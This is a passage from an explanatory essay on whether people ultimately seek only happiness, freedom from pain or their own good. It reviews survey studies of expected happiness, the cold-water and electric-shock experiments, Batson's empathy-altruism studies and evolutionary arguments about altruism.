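To find out what the students cared about besides their own happiness, Benjamin and colleagues asked them to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, including health, romance, fun, physical comfort and their family's happiness. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each aspect helps predict the students' choices when the others stay the same.

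Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of the students' choices, accounting for 38% of the variation by itself. The eleven other aspects together accounted for 21%, and all twelve accounted for 41%. When expected happiness rose by one point on a seven-point scale, choice moved by 0.46 of a point on a six-point scale. The figure was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 for control over one's life, 0.08 for family happiness and 0.06 for social status.

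These extra effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and they matter more in some decisions than in others. Adding the other aspects to happiness raised the share of variation explained by 2 percentage points in the fruit scenario and by 13 in the internship scenario, from 24% to 37%.

The figure for happiness may also be too high. Some things may attract people directly and also make them happier. For instance, a student may want to work with a particular professor and also expect to enjoy it. If the survey does not ask about such a factor, the regression attributes its whole effect on people's choices to happiness.

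We should expect people's choices to largely match what they think would make them happiest even if hedonism is false, since people are usually pleased to get what they want, whatever their reason for wanting it. Only choices that go against people's expected happiness can count against hedonism.

More people make such choices than the average suggests. Most respondents picked the option they thought less happy in at least one scenario, although very few did so in half the scenarios or more. Some of the Denver patients also chose three times between an artistic career that would bring fame after death and a better-paid career, with a different salary each time. On average, 12% chose the career they thought less happy at a given salary, but 22% did so for at least one of the three salaries. So a person who chooses the option they think happier in one scenario may still be willing to give up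 some happiness on different terms.

### Could the disagreements be errors?

Students may have reported their expected happiness inaccurately. If so, purpose or status might seem to matter only because they were correlated with happiness that the answers missed. Benjamin and colleagues therefore surveyed 230 students twice, weeks or months apart, and used the differences between their answers to estimate and correct for this error. After the correction, the effect of happiness rose from 0.46 to 0.59, but purpose, control, family happiness and social status still had effects of 0.07 to 0.13.

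Asking both questions may also suggest to people that their answers should differ, so some respondents answered only one. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier then fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so asking both questions together may explain about a third of the gap. But 20% of the students said they had tried to keep their answers consistent, which would hide some real differences between them.

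Weakness of will doesn't explain the results either. The surveys also asked many respondents what they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from what they thought they would choose. When Benjamin and colleagues left those cases out, the other aspects of life still mattered. At the end, only 7% of the students said any choice they had made against their own happiness was a mistake. Many explained that they had weighed their happiness against that of family and friends, or against long-term success.

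The most important limit is that nobody who said they would take the job with more sleep, or give up a concert to help a stranger, had to do it. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose differently in real life. Social pressure alone is unlikely to explain the results, though, because in many of the disagreements people chose money, which is not usually an answer people give to look good.

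### Medical students and a survey of whole lives

A later study, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), examined a real decision. American medical students rank the hospital training posts they want, and a national programme uses the rankings to assign them. The study surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their lists. They reported their rankings, how happy or satisfied they expected to be in each post, and what else each offered, such as prestige.

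Benjamin and colleagues used these answers to work out how much of one feature a student would give up for more of another. They found that the trade-offs in the students' rankings differed substantially from those in their expected well-being. The students had already submitted their lists, so the gap is not limited to hypothetical choices.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Hannes Schwandt reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being?* (2015). They surveyed 2,632 people in the United States, asking each to rate their well-being and then whether any change they could make now would raise the rating. The idea is that someone who already gets as much well-being as she can will find no such change, while someone with other goals should easily find some, just as a shopper can easily spend more on food by spending less on everything else.

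About 40% of respondents could think of easy changes that would improve their well-being, but only 10 to 15% of the whole sample said that they had not made them because other goals were more important. The others who saw possible improvements, 30% or so of the sample, had only recently become able to make them or had not got round to it. In an article that the London School of Economics published in 2016, Fleurbaey and Schwandt concluded that about 90% of people seek to maximise their well-being. A revised version of the paper from the same year keeps the estimate of close to 90% but adds "and Fail?" to the title.

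The authors describe the 90% as an upper limit. A person may find no way to raise her rating because her other goals happen to lead to the same choices, or because she hasn't thought hard enough. The question also misses sacrifices that people no longer think they can change. A woman who gave up a job she loved to look after her father might not list "leave him" as something she could easily do, so the survey would count her as someone who maximises her own well-being.

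Those who said they had other goals mostly mentioned their families or their own future. They also reported higher well-being than the people whom the survey counted as maximisers. Fleurbaey and Schwandt suggest that people with good incomes and jobs are in a better position to make sacrifices, or that people who make sacrifices for others benefit later. The second explanation resembles the paradox of hedonism, but the survey questioned people only once, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

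### Mistaken predictions and other kinds of happiness

A hedonist may reply to all these surveys that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. Someone may choose a better-paid job over one that allows more sleep, then regret it because they are always tired. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010) allowed for this by comparing people's choices with how happy they expected to be, not with how happy they later felt. If a patient expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money anyway, a bad prediction can't explain the choice.

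The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues explain the mistake differently. They argue that people making a decision give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things that look rational, such as the size of a salary. If so, people may regret their choices, and 23% of the Cornell students thought they would regret any choice they had made against their own happiness. Even if Hsee and colleagues are right, though, something other than expected happiness can still affect what people choose.

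The more promising reply is that the surveys measure the wrong kind of happiness. A person might say she would have a happier life with more sleep, yet be moved by some other pleasure, perhaps the thrill of accepting the better offer. Benjamin and colleagues have some evidence on this. They asked roughly half of the Cornell students in the main comparison how happy they would be in the few minutes after choosing, and asked the others about their life as a whole. Answers to the first question predicted choice no better than answers to the second, and in both groups they disagreed with choice 22% of the time. In the study of medical students, expected happiness added up over time matched their choices less closely than expected satisfaction with life did.

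In the Denver surveys, too, satisfaction with life predicted choice best, accounting for 65% of the variation, against 55% for how happy people expected to feel during a typical week. This is awkward for hedonism, because satisfaction with life need not be a feeling. Someone may be satisfied because her children are doing well or because she has finished a difficult book, even if she spent most of the year tired and anxious. Fleurbaey and Schwandt doubt that people care about their satisfaction score as such. They think people work it out when surveyed, by considering the various things that matter to them. If that is right, someone who maximises her satisfaction is doing as well as she can at all her goals together. That is happiness in Hardie's inclusive sense, and she still has as many ultimate desires as before.

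A few people even preferred a way of life in which they expected to be less happy. At the end of their repeat survey, Benjamin and colleagues asked students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and which they expected would make them happier. Most chose 1990 for both. Among students whose two answers differed, more preferred 1990 than 1950. The researchers also asked about a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Again, among students whose two answers differed, more preferred the world with the freedoms.

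A hedonist can still say that these students were pursuing a pleasure that none of the questions covered, such as relief at not having to imagine a world without those freedoms. That might be true of some of them, but to show that it is, a researcher would have to measure the relief separately from the choice, as with Lincoln's peace of mind. Feelings are also difficult to measure because people may remember an experience as better or worse than it felt at the time.

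## Avoiding pain: the cold-water and electric-shock experiments

Bentham's second master, pain, is easier to study than happiness. Researchers can cause it in a laboratory at a strength they control, and people can rate it while they feel it instead of guessing how they would feel in a job they have never done.

Avoiding pain can't be everyone's only goal. Someone who wanted nothing else would accept a safe anaesthetic that kept her asleep for the rest of her life, and hardly anyone would accept that. A weaker claim is that people never accept more pain unless they expect some pleasure in return. Testing this claim requires first defining what counts as more pain.

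### What a pain minimiser would minimise

Suppose a dentist offers a patient two treatments. One hurts badly for five minutes and then stops, and the other aches for an hour and slowly fades. If the patient wants the least total pain, she may prefer the first. If she wants to avoid the most intense pain, she will prefer the second. If she cares about how she will remember the treatment, how each one ends may matter most. And if she dreads the wait, she may take whichever one the dentist can do today.

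In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people avoid the experience with more total pain or the one they remember as worse. They asked 32 male students at the University of California to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the researchers warmed the water to about 15°C without telling him. Most students found these last 30 seconds less painful, though still unpleasant. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. All of them expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

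The students also turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After a minute, the average reading was about 8.4 in both trials, and in the long trial it then fell by about 2.7. To keep the sums simple, suppose that discomfort is 8 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily from 8 to 6, so that it averages 7 over the last 30 seconds. Adding up the discomfort second by second gives:

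- Short trial: 60 × 8 = 480
- Long trial: (60 × 8) + (30 × 7) = 690

A student who wanted to minimise total pain would therefore choose the short trial. The exact ratings don't matter, because the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus some more.

Yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat the long trial. Kahneman and colleagues worried that the dial had drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so they ran the experiment again without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Only six of the original students thought the long trial had been shorter. Nine noticed no difference, and the rest knew it had lasted longer. One of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

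### The peak-end rule

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by what psychologists now call the *peak-end rule*. When people look back on an experience, their judgement of it is close to an average of its worst moment and its final moment, and its length makes little difference. With the same simple ratings, the possible quantities come out like this:

| What the student minimises | Short trial | Long trial | Choice |
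|---|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort | 480 | 690 | Short |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Average of worst and final moments | 8 | 7 | Long |
| Average over the whole trial | 8 | 7.7 | Long |

The rule also predicts that students whose discomfort fell at the end of the long trial would be more likely to choose it. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell, 17 did. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, so the two trials ended about equally badly for them, and only five chose the long one.

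The last row of the table gives a rival explanation, since adding a milder period to a painful one lowers the average. An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman helps separate the two explanations. People read discomfort ratings that a stranger had supposedly given every five minutes during an experience such as listening to a loud drill. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort. The overall averages are nearly equal (4.75 and 5), but the averages of the worst and final ratings are 6 and 8.

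Later research provides stronger evidence that people neglect an experience's duration than that its peak and end play a special role in how they judge it. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found that the peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's later judgements, while duration had almost no effect. But people's average feeling across the experience predicted their judgements about as well as the peak and end did. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes two studies that limit the peak-and-end finding further. In one, peaks and ends predicted people's judgements soon after an event, but less well three to seven weeks later. In the other, people judged whole days mainly by their average feeling and largely ignored how the day ended.

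### Do people minimise remembered pain?

Perhaps the students were minimising the pain they would remember rather than the pain they felt. They may have wanted a better memory for its own sake and been willing to suffer for it. Or they may have wanted to feel less pain in the third trial and judged from memory which option would hurt less.

Kahneman and colleagues favour the second reading. After choosing, most students wrongly rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall. The researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after the first 60 seconds. They didn't test this, but they seem likely to be right.

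On that reading, the students wanted to avoid pain but were mistaken about how to do it, just as a man who takes a wrong turning on his way home still wants to get home. So the experiment refutes the claim that people behave *as if* they were minimising total pain, but it leaves open whether avoiding pain was their goal.

Doctors have found a similar effect in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors left the instrument still for a short time at the end of some procedures, adding a period of milder discomfort. The patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant, and more of them came back for another. But the doctors hadn't told them about the extra time, so their return doesn't show that they would accept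 more pain for a better memory. Armitage points out that the trial did not examine what would happen if patients knew. If they still preferred the longer procedure after seeing the total pain of each, that would be much better evidence that people minimise remembered pain itself.

### Dread

The prospect of pain can be unpleasant too. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks. Some people dreaded the wait so much that they preferred a stronger shock sooner to a weaker one later.

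People who chose a strong shock now over a weaker one later did not minimise the pain of the shock, either in total or at its worst. But they may have minimised total unpleasantness, including that of waiting. Suppose a strong shock now rates 10 for unpleasantness, a weaker one later rates 8, and waiting for it adds 3. The weaker shock and the wait then total 11, so a person who counts the waiting will choose the stronger shock.

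Besides people's choices, Berns and colleagues had some evidence of dread from brain activity. Even when people had no decision to make, activity in parts of the brain that respond to pain increased at a different rate in extreme dreaders than in mild dreaders.

*Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2013) confirmed that dread is common. In one experiment, 33 people chose between different numbers of real shocks to the hand, at times up to about 15 minutes away. Twenty-six preferred to have the shocks sooner, and eight of these always did, no matter how many extra shocks that meant. The group as a whole chose the larger number of shocks about a third of the time. When 30 other people chose between imaginary dental appointments up to eight months away, half clearly preferred to get the pain over with, and three preferred to put it off.

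Story and colleagues also compared several formulas for how dread adds up. In each, the badness of a future pain is the total dread felt while waiting for it, plus the pain itself, which counts for less the further away it is. If dread were equally strong every day, even a minor pain would become unbearable to think about if it were far enough away. In the formula that best fitted the choices, dread starts weak and grows as the pain approaches. Suppose dread is 4 on the last day before an appointment, 2 on the day before that, then 1, halving with each earlier day. The total dread is 4 for a one-day wait, 6 for two days and 7 for three, and it never exceeds 8, however long the wait.

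The wording of the choice also mattered. People chose the sooner shocks 74% of the time when the experimenters described the shocks as an addition to a low baseline, and 67% of the time when they described the same shocks as a reduction from a maximum. If people were minimising pain plus dread, the wording could have had this effect only by changing the dread. That is plausible, but Story and colleagues inferred the strength of the dread from the choices themselves, so their data can't confirm it.

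### Feeling pain without minding it

If dread counts, people are avoiding something broader than pain in the ordinary sense, such as displeasure, which a person can feel before any pain begins. Neurologists have also described patients whose condition suggests that a person can have pain without the displeasure.

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel reported a woman who could tell sharp from dull contact anywhere on her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, struck or pinched her, and never tried to get away. The condition is called *pain asymbolia*, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six more patients who could identify painful contact but did not pull away from it. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, the patients did not seem worried about this and seemed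 unable to learn to protect themselves.

If these patients do feel pain, the sensation alone is not enough to make a person avoid it, and the rest of us must be avoiding its unpleasantness. Hedonists can accept this, since their theory was always about displeasure. But it makes the theory harder to test, because "unpleasant" can come to mean whatever a person wants to stop, just as "satisfaction" came to mean whatever moved the mother in Hume's example.

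The patients may have lost more than the unpleasantness of pain. Berthier's six patients didn't react to threatening gestures either, and five ignored spoken threats, so perhaps they had stopped caring about danger to their bodies in general. It is also unclear which injury causes the condition. Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the damage often extended into neighbouring areas and that no later study had replicated the finding.

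### Pain that people choose

Healthy people who strongly dislike pain also choose to endure it. Marathon runners keep going on sore legs, many people like chilli that burns their mouths, and some pilgrims climb to a shrine on their knees. People will also suffer to spare someone else, though that raises the separate question of altruism.

We can compare these cases by imagining a harmless pill that would take away the pain and change nothing else. The runner might well take it, because she puts up with the pain only to finish the race. The chilli eater probably wouldn't, because the burn is his reason for choosing a hot dish over a milder one. For the pilgrim, the pill could defeat the purpose of the climb. If so, the chilli eater and the pilgrim want the pain, either for itself or for something they can get only through it, and are not keeping it as low as their other goals allow.

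The usual reply is that everyone who chooses pain is avoiding a greater displeasure. The runner would feel disappointed if she stopped, the chilli eater would find a mild dish dull, and the pilgrim would feel guilty about breaking a vow. These explanations may be true, but as with Lincoln's peace of mind, researchers can test them only if they name the displeasure in advance and then change or measure it.

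### Shocks instead of thoughts

Boredom is an obvious candidate, and a well-known experiment seemed to support it. Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, gave students a sample electric shock and asked whether they would pay, out of an imagined $5, to avoid another. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone in a bare room and was told to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could also press a button to shock themselves again.

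Among participants who had said they would pay to avoid being shocked, 12 of 18 men (67%) and 6 of 24 women (25%) gave themselves at least one shock. One man did so 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they chose to shock themselves.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, went back to the data and disagreed. They make several points:

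- Most of these students (57%) never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice.
- The students had rated the shock only slightly unpleasant, at 4.1 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral.
- They rated the time alone "somewhat enjoyable" on average, and those who shocked themselves enjoyed it no less than those who didn't.
- When asked why they had pressed the button, 14 of the 18 mentioned curiosity or interest in the shock, and only four mentioned boredom.

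Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested the explanation with new experiments on 254 people in Germany. They first adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful, which addresses the complaint that Wilson's shock was too mild. Even so, 62 of 70 people (89%) in the first experiment shocked themselves. They could choose weaker, familiar, stronger or random shocks, and most tried all four. Across all the experiments, men were no more likely than women to press a button, so the large difference in the original study may have been chance.

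A person who only wanted relief from boredom should have chosen the least painful distraction. In the third experiment, one button gave no shock, yet 88% of participants still shocked themselves. In the fourth, Eder and colleagues showed some people pleasant topics they had listed beforehand, to guide their thoughts, and prompted others with their worries. Those given pleasant topics enjoyed the time more, but they were not significantly less likely to shock themselves. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

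The timing is also hard to explain with boredom. People pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes and less as the session went on, when boredom should have been increasing.

Eder and colleagues think that curiosity explains the results better, and many of their participants gave it as their reason. They also found that fewer people shocked themselves in the second experiment, after trying every kind of shock beforehand (80%, compared with 89% in the first). This drop is weaker support than it looks, because their statistical test treated the 89% as an exact figure. A test that allowed for chance variation in both groups would not rule out chance as the explanation.

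A defender of the theory can still say that unsatisfied curiosity is itself unpleasant, and that a shock is less unpleasant than staying curious. This would explain a first press better than a hundredth. It also predicts that people should feel better for having pressed. In the fourth experiment, people who gave themselves more shocks tended to end in a worse mood, relative to how they started, than those who gave themselves fewer. Perhaps people whose mood was already getting worse pressed more often, but these ratings give no evidence that the shocks spared anyone a greater displeasure.

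## Self-interest: Batson's experiments on helping

People sometimes accept pain to spare someone else. If even one of them does so because she ultimately wants the other person to be better off, then pleasure, happiness and freedom from pain all fail as root goals. So does every other candidate that concerns only a person's own state, such as her survival or the level of some chemical in her brain. Experiments on helping therefore test all these candidates together.

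*Psychological egoism* is the view that all of a person's ultimate desires are for their own good, whatever that consists in. Psychological hedonism is one version. In this debate, philosophers use *altruism* to mean an ultimate desire for another person's good. If a man drives his neighbour to hospital only because he hopes to borrow her ladder, he is helping her, but his desire for her to get there is instrumental.

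Biologists use the word differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (revised in 2025), they call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own fitness, roughly the number of descendants it will have, and raises the fitness of others. An organism doesn't need a mind to do that. A mother who wants her son to do well for his own sake is an altruist in the philosophers' sense, but usually not in the biologists', because helping him raises her own fitness. So even if natural selection tends to eliminate biological altruism, people may still have ultimate desires for the good of others.

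### The experiment with Elaine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* repeats the writer John Aubrey's story about Hobbes giving money to a beggar. Asked why, Hobbes said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. If he wanted only his own relief, he might have kept his money and crossed the street. The American psychologist Daniel Batson built a series of experiments on the difference between helping someone and escaping the sight of their distress.

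Batson believes that empathy produces altruism, a claim he and Shaw call the empathy-altruism hypothesis in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991). By empathy he means feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need, as opposed to feeling upset or alarmed oneself. There is good evidence that people who feel empathy help more, including an online study of 680 people in 2018. But an egoist can accept this evidence and say that people help in order to stop feeling empathy, because it is unpleasant.

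In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, students watched another student, Elaine, do a task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. They thought they were watching her live on closed-circuit television, but it was a recording, and Elaine was working with the researchers. She looked very uncomfortable during the shocks, and after the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take her place.

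The researchers varied how much empathy the students felt by giving each one a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different. They varied how easily students could escape by telling some that they could leave if they said no, and others that if they said no they would have to watch eight more trials.

A student who wants only to relieve her own distress should leave if she can, and should help if the alternative is to keep watching. A student who wants Elaine to stop suffering gains nothing by leaving. Batson assumed that students with little empathy would mostly want relief for themselves, so the egoist and the altruist disagree about only one of the four groups:

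| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | Both predict little helping | Egoist predicts little helping, altruist predicts much |
| Difficult escape | Both predict much helping | Both predict much helping |

An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the share of students who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
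| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

These percentages match groups of 11 in which 2, 10, 7 and 9 people agreed. With groups that small, the difference between 91% and 82% is not meaningful, but the difference between 18% and 91% is too large to put down to chance. Batson and colleagues found the same pattern with a different person in need and a different way of making escape easy.

The pattern did not hold in a version where Batson's team told students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Helping then followed the egoist's predictions, even among students who reported a good deal of empathy. An altruist can explain this, since someone who wants to help Elaine may want even more to avoid severe pain. But it means that these students' concern for her, if genuine, was one desire among several and not the strongest.

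### Other things a helper might gain

Students who felt for Elaine may have expected to go on thinking about her after they left. Few people who left their mother in grave distress would expect to stop worrying about her. If the students expected the same, leaving would have brought them no relief, and they would have helped for their own sake even when escape was easy. For this reason, the older Stanford entry concluded that egoists could account for all of Batson's results.

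The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has since changed its assessment because of an experiment that Stocks and colleagues published in 2009. They varied how easy people thought it would be to put the other person's suffering out of their minds. Empathy still went with more helping when people thought forgetting would be comparatively easy. The current entry accepts that, in situations like the one with Elaine, altruism explains helping better than relief of one's own distress does.

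Perhaps people help because they are afraid of what others will think. In 1986 Batson, Jim Fultz and colleagues had students read notes from a lonely first-year student, "Janet Arnold", who was hoping to find a friend. They told some students to imagine how she felt and others to be as objective as possible. Each student then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her. Some believed Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. The others answered in a sealed envelope and believed nobody would know.

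If fear of blame explained why empathy makes people help, empathy should have made no difference in secret. The average amounts of time that students offered, on the study's own scale, were as follows:

| | Told to be objective | Told to imagine her feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Others would know | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Nobody would know | 1.29 | 2.44 |

Empathy added about one point whether or not anyone would know what students offered. Students also offered more when nobody would know, whereas fear of blame would lead us to expect them to offer less. The 2018 online study suggests that asking people to imagine someone's feelings may do little to increase their empathy, and that asking them to be objective reduces it. The two groups would still differ in empathy, but the "high" group may just be feeling what people ordinarily feel.

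A sealed envelope doesn't prevent guilt, because a student who leaves Janet lonely still knows that she has done so. Egoists can use guilt to explain even the most extreme cases of helping. In-Mind's *Altruism* suggests that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be escaping the guilt and shame he would feel if he let his comrades die. Researchers can test this explanation by giving people a good excuse for not helping. If people help only to keep a clear conscience, the excuse should make them help less. Batson and his collaborators tested whether people help to reward themselves or to avoid punishing themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the evidence is against these explanations too, though some researchers remain unconvinced.

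The doubters include the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. In *Unto Others* (1998), they argue that rewards inside a person's head are much harder to rule out than money or praise, and that the failure of simple versions of egoism doesn't refute more complicated ones. Batson replies in his review, also titled *Unto Others* (2000), that experiments had already excluded the only new egoistic explanations they offer.

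Another proposal is that empathy makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. In a 1990 experiment by Dovidio and colleagues, participants heard about a young woman with two different problems, and the researchers had them feel empathy for her over one of the two. Empathy increased helping only with that problem, although someone who just wanted the lift of doing a good deed could have got it by helping with either. An egoist might answer that solving the problem participants had been sad about would cheer them up more, and this experiment doesn't exclude that.

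### Does the helper confuse herself with the other person?

In 1997 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a different kind of objection. They suggested that when we feel close to someone, we partly lose the distinction between that person and ourselves. If a helper sees herself in the person she helps, her concern may be for herself. The psychologist Melvin Lerner had earlier written of our kindness towards "our own sweet, innocent selves".

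Cialdini and colleagues measured this sense of oneness with two questions. Participants looked at seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and chose the pair that best represented their relationship with the person in need. They also rated how much they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and that person. In three studies, oneness predicted helping, and empathy appeared to play no causal role. Batson and colleagues then ran two experiments to correct what they saw as faults in the method, and again found a clear effect of empathy.

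The circles also probably don't measure the belief on which the objection depends. If Sophia saves money at 30 to live comfortably at 70, she is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. A helper would be looking after herself in the same way only if she believed that she and the person in need were literally one person. Feeling similar or close to somebody is not enough. May points out that anyone who believed she existed in two separate bodies would be delusional. A helper with this belief would also have no reason to change places with Elaine, since she would think the same person would get the shocks either way.

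### What Batson's experiments leave open

The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies one egoistic explanation that nobody has tested systematically. Many people believe in a God who sees everything they do and punishes those who refuse to help. Believers might offer Janet their time to avoid this punishment, since a sealed envelope would not hide a refusal from God. This would explain the results only if they also thought God was more likely to punish them for refusing when they felt empathy, but the explanation based on fear of blame needed a similar assumption about other people.

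Very young children also help, and they are unlikely to fear divine punishment. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room to pick up a clothespin an experimenter had dropped, without a reward and even if they had to leave a new toy. But these studies control for other selfish motives much less carefully than Batson's. The children may have wanted approval, or adults may have rewarded them for helping in the past.

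The other open possibilities are that people help for reasons that are neither selfish nor altruistic:

- They may ultimately want to uphold a moral principle, such as fairness. Batson himself says there is no clear evidence for or against this.
- They may ultimately want to comply with the norms of their culture, whether or not these are moral norms.
- They may help out of habit or innate disposition, with no ultimate desire behind it. A man who has held doors open for years may do it without wanting anything.

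Batson would need to rule these out to show that altruism exists, but not to refute egoism. An ultimate desire for fairness would also refute egoism, as would the madman's desire for a tea party in the cathedral. Habit is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts it against egoism, but a habit isn't a desire, so an egoist could still hold that all our ultimate *desires* are selfish. He could not, however, say that people do everything for their own good.

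### Paying to spare a stranger

The students who watched Elaine could only agree to take her place or refuse. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, instead measured how much money people would give up to prevent pain. They split 160 people into 80 pairs, each with a "decider" and a "receiver" who did not know each other's identity. Each decider made 150 to 160 choices between options such as 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. The researchers matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold, kept the decisions secret and carried out one decision at the end.

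According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger. To add shocks, they needed 30p each for themselves and 50p each for the stranger. These are not large sums. Someone who needed the average 50p per extra shock would take the £15 in the example, giving a stranger three more shocks for an extra £5. When the same people could donate some of their winnings to charity, they gave 20% on average.

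Other researchers have found the same effect, but it depends on the details of the choice. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, found it in 63 people, who turned down more offers when the shocks would go to someone else. But the same people were least willing of all to take shocks themselves when another person would get the money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, replicated the effect in 80 people when extra shocks earned them money, but not when extra shocks saved them from losing money. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version with imaginary shocks, in which people chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% when they were for themselves.

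People may dislike making money from someone else's pain more than they dislike the pain itself. When participants in *Social redistribution of pain and money* divided shocks between themselves and another person, only 15 of 47 took more than half of the shocks themselves, whereas in Crockett's experiment more than half of the deciders favoured the stranger. Brain scans are consistent with this. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes a later study in which the people who most favoured the stranger had a weaker response to money earned by shocking others, measured in a brain region that responds to rewards. How strongly participants' brains responded to the other person's pain did not predict their choices.

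That would suggest a moral principle against profiting from harm rather than concern for the stranger. But Volz and colleagues found that people were about as reluctant to shock someone when the money would go to that person as when they would keep it themselves, although the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance. This looks more like reluctance to hurt anyone.

An egoist can say that the deciders paid to avoid guilt, which they could feel even if their choices were secret. Crockett and colleagues did not vary how guilty people would feel, whereas Batson varied how easily people could leave. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against egoism than his experiment with Elaine.

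### Would natural selection produce selfish parents?

Sober and Wilson have an argument that doesn't depend on experiments. Parents who reliably look after their children leave more descendants, so we can ask which motives would make a parent most reliable.

A mother who ultimately wants only pleasure and the avoidance of pain will feed her hungry baby only if she notices it is hungry, feels bad about it and believes that feeding the baby will make her feel better. If she feels fine, or thinks a walk would cheer her up more, the baby goes hungry. A mother who wants her baby to be well for its own sake only has to notice that it is hungry and know what to do.

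A mother with both motives would be the most reliable, because one can work when the other fails. If each motive alone would get her to feed the baby on 90% of occasions, and they fail independently, both will fail on only 1% of occasions, so she will feed the baby 99% of the time. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely egoistic motives.

In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2007), the philosopher Stephen Stich, who co-wrote the Stanford entry, finds none of their arguments convincing, but he thinks the strongest raises deep questions about how the mind is built. That argument treats the mother's belief that feeding the baby will make her feel better as an ordinary belief, which she could lose through bad luck or bad reasoning. Stich objects that evolution might have fixed this belief in place, cut off from the rest of what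 she thinks. Some mental states do seem to resist evidence in this way. A visitor on a glass walkway may know that it is safe and still be unable to shake off the sense that she will fall. A mother with an equally stubborn belief about feeding her baby could be selfish and still be entirely reliable in feeding it.

The philosopher Armin Schulz reassessed the dispute in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), and in 2018 he argued that natural selection could favour altruism because it is efficient. A selfish mother has to work out each time whether helping her baby will serve her own ends. A mother who wants her baby to be well for its own sake can skip that step, which saves time and effort even if the selfish reasoning would always have been right.

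## Brain chemicals: what dopamine does and does not do

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells in the brain use to signal to others. People don't consciously aim at it when they eat, fall in love or check their phones, though they sometimes say they do these things for "a hit of dopamine". People ate and fell in love long before the late 1950s, and nobody knew until then that dopamine carried signals in the brain. The more serious claim is that a mechanism in the brain steers everything we do towards more dopamine, whatever we have in mind. Batson's experiments don't exclude this. A student might want Elaine to stop suffering for Elaine's sake, and the mechanism that gave the student this desire might work by raising dopamine.

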